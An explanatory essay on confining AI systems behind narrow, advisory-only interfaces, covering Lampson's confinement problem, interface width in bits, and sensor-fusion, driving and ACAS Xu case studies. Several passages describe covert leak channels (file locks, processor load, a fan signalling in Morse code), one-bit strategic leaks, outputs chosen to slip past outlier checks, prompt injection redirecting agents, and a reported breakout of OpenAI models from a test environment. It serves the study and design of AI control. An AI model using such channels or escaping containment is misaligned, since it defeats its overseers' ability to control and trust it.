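# Confining AI Behind Narrow Interfaces, and How Useful Advisory-Only Systems Can Be

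## What it means to confine an AI behind a narrow interface

Confinement, in AI safety, means limiting what an AI system can read, write and act on, whatever its aims. For example, a neural network might receive images of the road from a car's camera and be able to output only "brake" or "do not brake". Its output goes to a conventional program, not directly to the brakes. That program also receives the car's speed, and it controls the braking. It can ignore a "brake" output that lasts for a single video frame, limit how hard the car brakes, or do nothing because the car is already stopped. Similar systems exist. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) for the machine-learning component of an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians.

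The interface is all the inputs and outputs allowed to cross the boundary around the AI. Here, camera images go in and one of two words comes out. The conventional program is a trusted wrapper, which is checkable software that surrounds the model and ultimately controls what happens. Engineers can read and test its few rules one by one, which is much harder with the millions of learned numbers inside a network.

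The brake network is also advisory-only, because it cannot act itself and only informs a program that decides. An agent, by contrast, takes actions in pursuit of a goal, usually through software tools. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents built on language models now read files, call tools, browse the web, edit stored data and keep going over long tasks. The survey's main recommendation is to enforce boundaries through the structure of the system rather than through instructions in a prompt. For example, a developer can confine a model by withholding permission to delete files, instead of only asking it not to delete them.

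### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem predates the AI systems it now concerns. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can keep the service away from anything the customer has not handed over, but the service can still do its job badly or pass the data to the service's owner. Bad work can be detected from wrong outputs, whereas a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the "confinement problem".

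He then listed the ways he could think of that a service could leak data to its owner. A service with memory can store the data and hand it over when its owner next calls. It can also write a file into the owner's directory, send a message, or encode data in the bill, since the owner has to see a copy. File locks work too. If the operating system stops one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, the service can open the file to send a 1 and leave it closed to send a 0, and the owner reads the bit by trying to open the same file. With two more files serving as clocks, the service can send a stream of bits. It can also signal by alternating between heavy computation and idling, which changes the load on the machine enough for a program running alongside to notice. That signal is noisy and slow, but a suitable code can carry a message through it reliably as long as the effect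 on the machine is not zero.

Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. His remedies also work well for the brake network. A confined program must keep no memory between calls, and it may call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. The caller, not the confined program, must determine what goes into every legitimate and covert channel, a rule he called masking. To mask the bill, the customer computes the sum from published prices, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. To mask the brake network's output, the wrapper allows only the two permitted words and reads them at set times, say ten times a second, so the network can't send extra information through other words or the timing of its output.

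### From leaky programs to AI

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had proposed keeping advanced AI inside simulated worlds until people understood how it behaved. Confinement is also called containment or, informally, "boxing", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats the three terms as synonyms. The discussion stayed fairly abstract for a long time. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for isolating hostile AIs with hypervisors (the software that keeps virtual machines apart), describes itself as the first work, to its authors' knowledge, to work out AI confinement in detail at the level of computer systems.

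Lampson wanted to stop a customer's secrets from getting out. With an AI, people also want to stop harmful actions, but the machine must still output something or there is no point in running it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates an early argument by Chalmers that completely imprisoning a machine in a virtual world means keeping all information about the real world from it, so it cannot help with any real problem. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Chalmers as saying that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". Every useful design therefore leaves some opening, and the practical debate is about how large it should be and who should watch it.

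Containment also faces a theoretical objection. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. *On Controllability of AI*, which is otherwise pessimistic about containment, concedes that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. A narrow interface avoids much of the difficulty because the wrapper's designers do not have to predict what the network will compute. They need an acceptable response to each of its possible outputs, "brake" and "do not brake".

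A narrow interface can only contain harm that passes through it, and leaks can bypass it. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send signals in Morse code. Sealed hardware, fixed timing and a patient search for forgotten channels defend against leaks, but not against harm through permitted outputs. For example, "brake" may be a permitted output for a driving system, but it is dangerous at motorway speed with a lorry close behind. To prevent this kind of harm, the wrapper has to judge or limit the output itself. This gets harder as the output gets richer, and it is hardest for Oracles, hypothetical and very capable AIs that affect the world only by answering questions, because people can fall for traps and social engineering in the answers.

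### Errors by accident and outputs chosen for their effect

The brake network may be wrong because the sun is low, or because few pedestrians in its training data wore dark coats. A more capable system might instead produce an output because of the output's predicted effects. The system need not be conscious or malicious for this to happen. Training only has to make its outputs depend on predicted consequences that its developers did not want.

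In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind strategy paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction. They call it a mistake when an AI causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They call it misalignment when the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct. For mistakes they recommend ordinary safety engineering: testing, better models, staged deployment, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and "shields" that verify that an action is safe before it happens. For misalignment they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, subject to access control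 and monitoring.

The split matters because statistics help protect against accidental errors but hardly at all against deliberate ones. Suppose engineers measure one false "brake" in every 1,000 frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, a wrapper that waited for three in a row would cut false alarms to one in a billion. In practice, a shadow that causes an error in one frame is still there in the next, so the gain is much smaller, but engineers can measure it. Now suppose the system chooses its outputs deliberately. It can be right on a million test frames and then wrong on a frame where an error does serious harm, so the measured error rate puts no limit on the damage.

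Security engineers have dealt with this for decades. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham described their job as programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrasted it with Murphy's computer, which Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, explains as one that suffers only random errors. One of Anderson and Needham's cases shows the difference. A large British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the central computers were busy, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN and took the money. Testing with damaged cards would not have warned the bank, because wear and tear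 would almost never have made a card work for another account.

For the brake network, planning for accidents is probably enough. There is little reason to think that a small image classifier models the consequences of its outputs, and assuming the worst would make the wrapper reject a lot of good advice. We can't be as confident about a capable language model. The intent can also come from outside the AI. Jing and colleagues describe attacks in which instructions hidden in the content a tool returns redirect the agent that reads it. A wrapper for such an agent has to allow for deliberately chosen outputs even if the model itself is well behaved.

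### The width of an interface in bits

If an AI may choose among N permitted outputs, the width of its interface is log₂ N bits per message. A choice between two outputs carries 1 bit, a choice from a menu of 1,000 carries about 10, and a 200-word reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 words carries up to about 3,100, because each word contributes up to 15.6 bits. Messages add up, so an AI that outputs one bit ten times a second can send 36,000 bits in an hour. This measure counts only the intended outputs, not information that leaks in other ways, such as through the computer's fan.

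Narrow interfaces have two benefits. First, a designer can decide what the wrapper should do with each of two possible outputs, or even a thousand, but nobody can do this for every possible 200-word reply. Second, large secrets take a long time to leak. At ten bits a second, a one-gigabyte file would take about 25 years.

An AI that can output only a few bits can still cause serious harm. One bit is the narrowest output that carries any information, but if that bit starts or stops a power station, a "stop" on a winter evening with no spare capacity could black out a region. How much harm the bit can do depends on what the wrapper connects it to. If the wrapper accepts "stop" only when other stations can cover the loss, the output is still one bit, but the worst case is far milder.

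*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes the corresponding argument about leaks, starting from Lampson's service and its bill. The customer can bound the total leak by multiplying the capacity of the hidden channel by the number of messages. A strategic program, unlike an ordinary one, has a reason to use that small capacity for the most damaging part of the data. If the service and its owner share enough background knowledge to identify the most damaging fact, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan, the channel only has to carry the answer, which takes one bit for a yes-or-no fact.

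He argues that limiting capacity still limits harm if the sender is not strategic, if the two parties have no shared way to settle on a damaging fact, or if the remaining capacity is smaller than the information content of the most harmful fact available. The last condition is easy to meet when the harm requires sending a lot of data, as with the gigabyte file, but nearly impossible to meet when a single yes or no is enough. The note offers no experiment, but the central step of its argument is hard to dispute, and the harm in the power station example does not even require an accomplice at the other end.

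### The cost of confinement

Confinement also has drawbacks, and the fair way to measure them is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the restriction. The drawbacks are any drop in performance, plus the delay, expense and human labour the restriction adds. Suppose a model completes 90 out of 100 tasks when it can use its tools freely, and 75 when a person must approve each result. Performance falls by 15 points, and if every approval takes ten minutes, people also spend nearly 17 hours on the batch. Comparing a confined old model with an unconfined new one would mix the effect of the restriction with the difference in ability. Whether the confined system is worth having is a separate question, which requires a comparison with no AI at all. If people using older software managed 40 of those tasks, 75 is still a large improvement.

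This would not have surprised Lampson, who promised only that a confined program would be unable to leak, not that it would still work once confined. He also warned that enforcement might be expensive, and suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a cheaper option for customers who could accept some leakage. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only slightly, while closing the covert ones imposes a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

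Confinement can be just as burdensome today. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the company tightened its training and evaluation environments. OpenAI said this took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), some training stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned runs stayed on hold after that.

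### Seven cases

Confined systems differ mostly in what crosses the boundary and who checks it, and the seven cases below vary both. In collision avoidance and medical advice, for example, the output can be very narrow (a choice among five advisories carries about 2.3 bits), but the reader may be a fixed program or a busy person. The cases include proofs because a wide output isn't always hard to check. A small program can verify every step of a proof that runs to thousands of lines.

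| Case | What crosses the boundary | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera networks in aircraft and cars | A measurement with an error attached | A program that combines several sensors |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | One of five permitted advisories | Conventional flight software or a pilot |
| Oracles | Answers to questions | The people who asked, or an automatic test of the answer |
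| AI advice to doctors | A finding or a recommendation | The doctor |
| Outputs accepted only with a proof | A solution and a proof that it meets a precise requirement | A proof-checking program |
| Language-model agents behind a security layer | Requests to use software tools | Conventional code that allows or blocks each request |
| Frontier models cut off from the internet | Whatever traffic the laboratory permits | The laboratory's network controls and staff |

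## Camera networks as noisy sensors in aircraft and cars

An aircraft approaching a runway can calculate its position from a camera image, and a neural network can do the hardest part, picking out the runway. Engineers can use such a network without letting it steer. They treat its output as a noisy measurement, one that contains some error, like a reading from a satellite receiver.

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes a landing system from Airbus that works this way. The network marks landmarks in the image, such as the four corners of the runway, and attaches an uncertainty to each. A conventional program has the real coordinates of those corners, so it can calculate the camera's position from where they appear in the image. It also converts the uncertainty from pixels into metres. A filter then combines this position with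 measurements from the other navigation sensors. If the controller receives only the combined estimate, the network can affect the controls only through that estimate.

This is a narrow interface. If the network places four corners to the nearest half pixel in a 224-by-224-pixel image, the eight coordinates carry about 70 bits, compared with up to 3,100 bits for a 200-word reply. The wrapper's designers also know what each number means, so they can have the program check it against geometry.

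### How a filter weighs two estimates

The usual program for this kind of sensor fusion is the Kalman filter. It keeps a running estimate of the position, together with a variance (the square of the standard deviation). Before each new camera image, the filter predicts where the aircraft should be by now, and then it corrects the prediction with the camera's measurement. In one dimension, with prediction x and variance P, and measurement z with variance R, the correction is:

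K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)P

K is the weight on the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that the aircraft is 1,000 m from the runway, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the camera network gives 1,004 m, with a standard deviation of 3 m. Then P is 1, R is 9 and K is 0.1, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the camera's figure, to 1,000.4 m. The new variance is 0.9, a standard deviation of about 0.95 m, so even a sensor with three times the prediction's standard deviation improves the estimate slightly.

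All of this depends on the uncertainty the network outputs. If the same network reported a standard deviation of 1 m when its true error was 3 m, K would rise to 0.5 and the estimate would jump by 2 m. Klushyn and colleagues therefore treat the uncertainty as necessary for the system to work, not as an optional diagnostic. They freeze a trained network and train small additional parts that output only the uncertainties. The network's original predictions stay the same, so engineers do not have to validate them again. The additions increase computation by 4–16%.

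### Errors that occur together

The calculation above assumes that the two errors are independent, but they might not be. For example, if the prediction came partly from a second camera, glare on a wet runway could cause both errors.

Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The filter still puts a weight of 0.9 on the better estimate and 0.1 on the worse one, but the true variance of the result now has a third term:

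0.9² × 1² + 0.1² × 3² + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 × 3 = 1.33

The standard deviation is about 1.15 m, which is worse than the better sensor alone. The filter still computes 0.95 m because its formula leaves out the third term. With these weights, any correlation above about 0.19 makes the combination worse than the better sensor.

Engineers who know the correlation can build it into the filter. The best weights here would be about 1.27 and −0.27, and would cut the error to 0.79 m. The worse sensor gets the negative weight because a shared cause pushes both readings the same way but pushes the worse sensor's further, so if the worse sensor reads higher, the truth is probably lower than both. However, the correlation is hard to know and can change with the weather, and a filter that relies heavily on wrong weights of this kind would do more damage than a simple one.

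### Rejecting outliers

A filter can also test a reading before using it. With a prediction error of 1 m and a sensor error of 3 m, the gap between prediction and reading should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 m. Under a common rule, the filter discards any reading more than three standard deviations from the prediction, which is about 9.5 m here. A reading 12 m off would therefore have no effect. The filter would also discard about one good reading in 370.

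A steady bias of 2 m easily passes the filter's outlier check because it is well under one standard deviation. Each frame then moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining distance towards the biased value. If no other sensor corrects it, and uncertainty about the aircraft's motion keeps K at 0.1, the error reaches 1.3 m after ten frames and nearly 1.8 m after twenty. The filter's estimate of its own uncertainty stays at 0.95 m.

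The test confines the network by ensuring that one accepted reading can move the estimate by at most 0.95 m (a tenth of 9.5 m). This protects well against an occasional wild error but poorly against outputs chosen to mislead. A network that always placed the aircraft 9 m beyond the current estimate would pass every time and move the estimate 9 m in ten frames, unless another sensor gave conflicting readings.

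### Checking a runway against its own geometry

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built the camera part of such a system and added a stronger check. They trained networks on about 10,000 runway images to predict the position of each runway corner and a standard deviation for it. The training penalised large errors most when the predicted uncertainty was small, and it also penalised needlessly large uncertainties. On 1,261 other images, the three versions of their design had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, and they processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop. The predicted uncertainties matched the actual errors fairly well, though the researchers suggested enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

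The runway check comes from satellite navigation, where engineers call it receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. A satellite receiver solves for four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With more than four satellites, the extra measurements should agree with the solution, and if they don't, something is wrong. The runway version works the same way. The four corners give eight numbers, but the aircraft's position and orientation take only six, so two are spare. The program finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and adds up the squared differences, each scaled by its stated uncertainty. If the total is too large, the program rejects the whole set.

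Valentin and colleagues tested this by altering the network's outputs so that the far end of the runway was 184 m out of place. No possible viewpoint fits such a runway, and the altered cases were clearly distinguishable from the normal ones. The result is encouraging, but the test covers only one large, artificial error. The check can also miss errors that shift all four corners together, because a slightly different viewpoint may fit the shifted corners perfectly. Valentin and colleagues note that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

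*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how wrong the estimated position could be when the check finds nothing. Aviation engineers call this limit a protection level. For each corner, the algorithm finds the kind of error that moves the position most while disturbing the fit least. It then takes the largest such error that the check could plausibly miss and adds an allowance for ordinary noise. If the result exceeds the maximum safe error for the manoeuvre, the system declares itself unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments.

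In a simulation with four corners and an error of one pixel, the limit on the distance along the approach was over 700 m when the aircraft was 2 km from the runway. Moving forward and tilting the nose change a head-on view in nearly the same way, so the camera alone can't easily separate the two. When other instruments supplied the aircraft's orientation, the limit fell below 140 m, and the sideways and height limits were about 2.5 m and 6 m. At 1 km, using 30 landmarks instead of 4 also cut the limit along the approach from over 400 m to under 26 m.

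These figures depend on assumptions that may not hold. Satellite operators have records of how often satellites fail, but nobody has equivalent records for landmarks found by a neural network. Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each landmark fails once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. Thirty landmarks that one network finds in one image probably do not fail independently, because the same patch of fog can displace many of them. The calculation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which may underestimate how often large errors occur. Klushyn and colleagues found that large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts on everyday photographs of people, although Valentin and colleagues found that it fitted the errors on their runway images well.

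### Inputs unlike the training data

A network's uncertainty estimates are only reliable on images similar to those it was trained on. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can be very confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. For example, it might misplace all four corners of a snow-covered runway while reporting low uncertainty and positions that are consistent with each other.

One way to detect such images is to train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress training images into a short code and then rebuild them. It should rebuild unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The wrapper can then switch from the main network to a simpler fallback controller. Another method is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the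 image is unfamiliar.

Both methods miss some cases. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild edges and textures may accurately reproduce a strange scene, because only their arrangement is unusual. Networks trained on the same images can share a blind spot and agree on a wrong answer, which is another case of correlated error.

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose a detector catches 99% of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. About 99 of every 100 warnings will then be false. At 30 frames a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every three or four seconds on average. Engineers can require several warnings in a row before the system hands over control, but then it reacts later. The system also needs something safe to hand control to. A car can usually brake, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation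 might kill the patient.

### Mobileye's two channels and its rules of the road

A filter can average noisy measurements of a car's position on the road, but it cannot correct for a missed pedestrian this way, because there is no sensible average of "pedestrian 20 m ahead" and "no pedestrian". Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, therefore processes data from its sensors separately for longer before combining it.

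Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two sensing channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Each channel builds a complete model of the surroundings, whereas the more common approach merges the sensor data first and builds a single model. Mobileye runs test cars on each channel alone. Its *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* explains that the safety rules apply to each model separately.

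Part of the reason is the amount of testing required. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argues that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this directly would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. If two channels fail independently, each can fail as often as once in about 32,000 hours, because the chance that both fail in the same hour is then one in a billion. Mobileye accordingly claims that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel, compared with hundreds of millions for sensors merged at the start.

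The weak point is the assumption that the channels fail independently. Mobileye multiplies the two channels' chances of missing an object, and argues that using different kinds of sensor makes the channels more independent. This is plausible, since darkness affects a camera but not a radar. But if 1% of each channel's failures had a shared cause, such as heavy spray or an object that neither channel's training covered, both would fail together about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times more often than the target. Testing each channel separately for 32,000 hours would not reveal this.

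Separate channels also cause more false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either channel detects an obstacle, an error in one channel is enough to cause an unnecessary stop, while a dangerous miss requires both to fail.

Once the car has a model of its surroundings, it still has to decide what to do. Mobileye treats this separately because there is no agreed truth to measure against. Two people will agree on whether a car is ahead, but they may disagree on whether to let it go first. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote five rules for such decisions, which they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

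- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take right of way that others have not given.
- Be careful where visibility is poor.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

They then turned the rules into mathematics. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes a time ρ to react, during which it might accelerate at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. For two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 79 m.

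With these definitions, the researchers proved that a car which responds correctly never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not brake harder than B or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules and proves that their safety conditions are optimal. The guarantee depends on B. To be safe against any braking, B would have to be infinite, which raises the distance in the example to 135 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because traffic could not flow normally, and they want regulators to choose the values. The proof also takes the distances and speeds as given, so if both channels miss a stationary lorry, the rules will permit the car to drive into it.

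### Extending the pattern to general AI

A proposal posted on an AI safety forum would apply the same engineering to general-purpose AI. It builds on Eric Drexler's idea of providing AI as many separate services. Each session handles one small subtask and then loses its memory. The model receives only what the subtask requires, in a fixed format with no spare bits, and its outputs are equally sparse. A detector holds back unfamiliar inputs, and separately built models check one another. The model is trained only in a simulator realistic enough that it can't distinguish it from the real world. Outer code, written and validated by people, makes the final decision. The author argues that such a model would be as reliable in use as in the simulator and could not betray its operators.

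The reliability argument is reasonable for accidental errors but weaker for rare ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that a system which fails once in N hours has at least a 13% chance of completing an N-hour test without failing. They also doubted that simulators could make up for this limit of testing. A simulator may accurately predict one driving program's accident rate and still be wrong about the next program's. The next program might make an odd manoeuvre once in 100 million times that confuses human drivers, and the simulator won't show the resulting accident if nobody has modelled that confusion.

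The outer program's control is the feature of the camera systems that carries over best to systems that output text or code. The program can always block a message or a piece of code, but it often lacks a good basis for doing so. It can use geometry to check a camera network's output about a runway. It can run tests on code, but they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. There is no test to run on advice about how to reorganise a hospital, and experts may disagree about the answer, just as drivers disagree about who should go first.

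The statistics used for noisy sensors transfer badly to programs, because two programs can't be usefully averaged the way position readings of 1,000 m and 1,004 m can. It also makes little sense to give a program a standard deviation, since small errors can have large effects. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in one line may let the wrong person into a system. Voting between models works for short answers that a program can compare exactly. For longer answers, a second model has to judge the first, and if both learned from much the same text, they may miss the same mistake.

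Deleting a session's memory is easy, but the work it leaves behind also acts as memory. A coding model that starts afresh each time still reads the files that earlier sessions wrote, and a comment or an odd variable name in them can carry information forward, which is another example of Lampson's storage channel. Sparse formats narrow this channel, but they also rule out the long, flexible outputs that make language models useful.

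Unfamiliar inputs are harder still to handle, because almost every long request is new in some respect. A strict detector would reject most of these requests, but loosening it would let through an attack written in ordinary prose. Engineers can replay a camera's recorded frames, so hiding the difference between simulator and reality is more realistic for a camera than for a model that reads today's news and live websites.

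The proposal suits some language tasks. For example, a model could read an invoice and output a date, a supplier number and a list of amounts. Ordinary code could then check the supplier number against a register and the amounts against the total. Another participant objected that the surrounding system only constrains the AI and does not control it. That is true, and it would matter a great deal for a model that wrote the company's software, but it hardly matters for the invoice reader.

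### What the interface costs in driving

Some developers have dropped the interface between perception and planning. A modular driving system passes defined quantities, such as positions and speeds, between separate parts. An end-to-end system instead learns to turn camera images directly into a planned path or control commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that each part of a modular system has a clear task and engineers can more easily see which one failed, but that the connections between parts are brittle. If the perception part outputs only "pedestrian, 20 m, standing still", the planner cannot take into account that the person is looking at a phone. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) also finds that end-to-end systems have fewer components but are much harder to interpret.

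End-to-end systems have improved quickly, at least in simulation. Bench2Drive, a popular benchmark, scores driving on how much of each route the car completes and how many offences it commits. *CLEAR* (2026) lists an earlier system, VAD, at 42.4 and others at around 60. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the best system reaches 94.7. Even a system with a high score can fail often. One variant in the same comparison scores 92.3 but succeeds on only 75% of the routes.

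Those scores rank end-to-end systems against one another, so they do not measure how much a modular interface reduces performance. Measuring that would require comparing similar networks, trained on the same data, with and without the interface. The benchmark is also small for a question about safety. Its 220 routes average 150 m, or 33 km in all, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were worried about accidents that happen once in many millions of kilometres. The routes are chosen to be difficult, which makes each kilometre more informative, but they can't reveal very rare failures.

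Mobileye's *Compound AI* argues for keeping perception, planning and control in separate layers so that engineers can refine each on its own. Mobileye sells such systems, so its preference is weak evidence about performance. But the survey points out that many end-to-end systems keep an internal structure and are end-to-end mainly in how they are trained. A developer could also let one network propose a path and have conventional code check it against Mobileye's distance rules. The code would need the other cars' positions and speeds, and an independent check would need its own sensors and perception software to measure them. The planner could then use everything in the image, but the car would still need a second system to measure the road, and its makers would still have to validate that system.

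## Aircraft collision avoidance with five permitted outputs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best manoeuvre for each of millions of situations in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. Researchers later trained small neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory. Checking these networks is easier than checking a driving network's proposed path, because engineers already have an approved answer for nearly every situation, while code that checks a path first has to measure the road again.

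Every second, the horizontal part of ACAS Xu outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the aircraft's heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3. A network confined to these outputs, which carry about 2.3 bits per decision, can't make the aircraft dive or stop its engine, but it can still turn the aircraft into the path of another.

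The choice depends on seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, which engineers call the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's own heading, also relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

### Why researchers replaced the table with networks

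Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how the table was made and why it was too big. Its designers modelled an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain results. A computer then scored every advisory in every situation, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary turns. The scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where neighbouring scores changed smoothly cut the table by a factor of 180, to 120 million situations with five scores each, but it still needed over 2 GB. Modern hardware can easily hold that much, but certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and the older ones needed something under about 120 MB.

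A network with about 600,000 learned numbers needs only 2.4 MB of storage. With ordinary training, it reproduced the table's turn advisories 72–74% of the time. The best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for errors that could change which advisory came first, and agreement on turns rose to 90–94%. Across the whole table, the network chose a different advisory in about 2% of situations, or 2.4 million.

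The large network also took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues split it into 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one ran at a time, which made them slightly faster than the table.

They then simulated 10 million encounters. The first set of small networks had near mid-air collisions about 25% more often than the table. After two changes to the training, the rate fell to 1.451 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table. Julian and colleagues count this as an improvement and credit the network's smoother behaviour between the table's entries. But if all encounters were weighted equally, the difference was 21 near-collisions out of nearly 1,500, which could easily be chance. The networks also reversed the direction of a turn more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for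 the table.

A network can perform well on average but poorly in dangerous situations. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with full ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched the table 92–99% of the time where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57–70% of the time where it was a turn. Most entries for distant aircraft are "clear of conflict", so a program that always gave that advisory would agree with most of the table without ever preventing a collision.

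The comparison probably makes the networks look worse than they were. Julian and colleagues trained them on a table with 120 million situations in total, while the 2026 comparison used five tables with nearly 90 million each. The networks seem to have learned an earlier, coarser table, so some of the disagreement may come from changes to the table.

### How Reluplex proves a property of a network

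Simulations can test only a finite number of the combinations of distance, angle and speed that a network accepts. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a program that can prove a statement about every input in a given range.

Each small network in the study has 300 internal units. A unit adds up its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we knew which units were passing on zero, the network would reduce to linear equations. The simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, could then determine whether any input breaks the rule we want to prove. But 300 units with two states each have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

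Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of unit states. It begins with the linear equations and lets some units temporarily break the positive-or-zero rule. It then repairs these units one at a time. If the same unit needs repair five times, the program splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of that unit. Meanwhile, it narrows the range of values each unit could have, which often settles the unit's state without a split. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the units, all the others were often settled.

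One property they checked was that if an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". The advisory with the lowest score wins, so the formal version is:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960,

then s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the intruder's direction and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the drone and the intruder in feet per second. Reluplex searched each of 42 networks for an input that satisfied the first line and broke the second. It found none, and the searches took nearly eight hours in total.

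Katz and colleagues tried to check ten such properties, and the completed checks took about ten days of computing. One property took 110 hours and held for 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on the claim that one network never outputs a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. In another case it found a mistake, an input for which a network's output differed from the table's. The program used rounded arithmetic to save time, so its results were not strictly guaranteed, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged.

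### Why a proof about one output does not keep two aircraft apart

The property about an intruder straight ahead covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. They will meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn moves the drone only about 7 m sideways. A network could therefore satisfy the property and still fail to prevent a collision, because avoiding one depends on the network's outputs ten or twenty seconds earlier.

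Proofs about single outputs also don't cover sequences of outputs. If a network alternated between strong left and strong right every second, each output would be a turn, but the drone would fly almost straight. To prove that two aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyse the network over many decisions, together with a model of how both aircraft move. Each advisory changes the next inputs and determines which of the 45 networks runs next.

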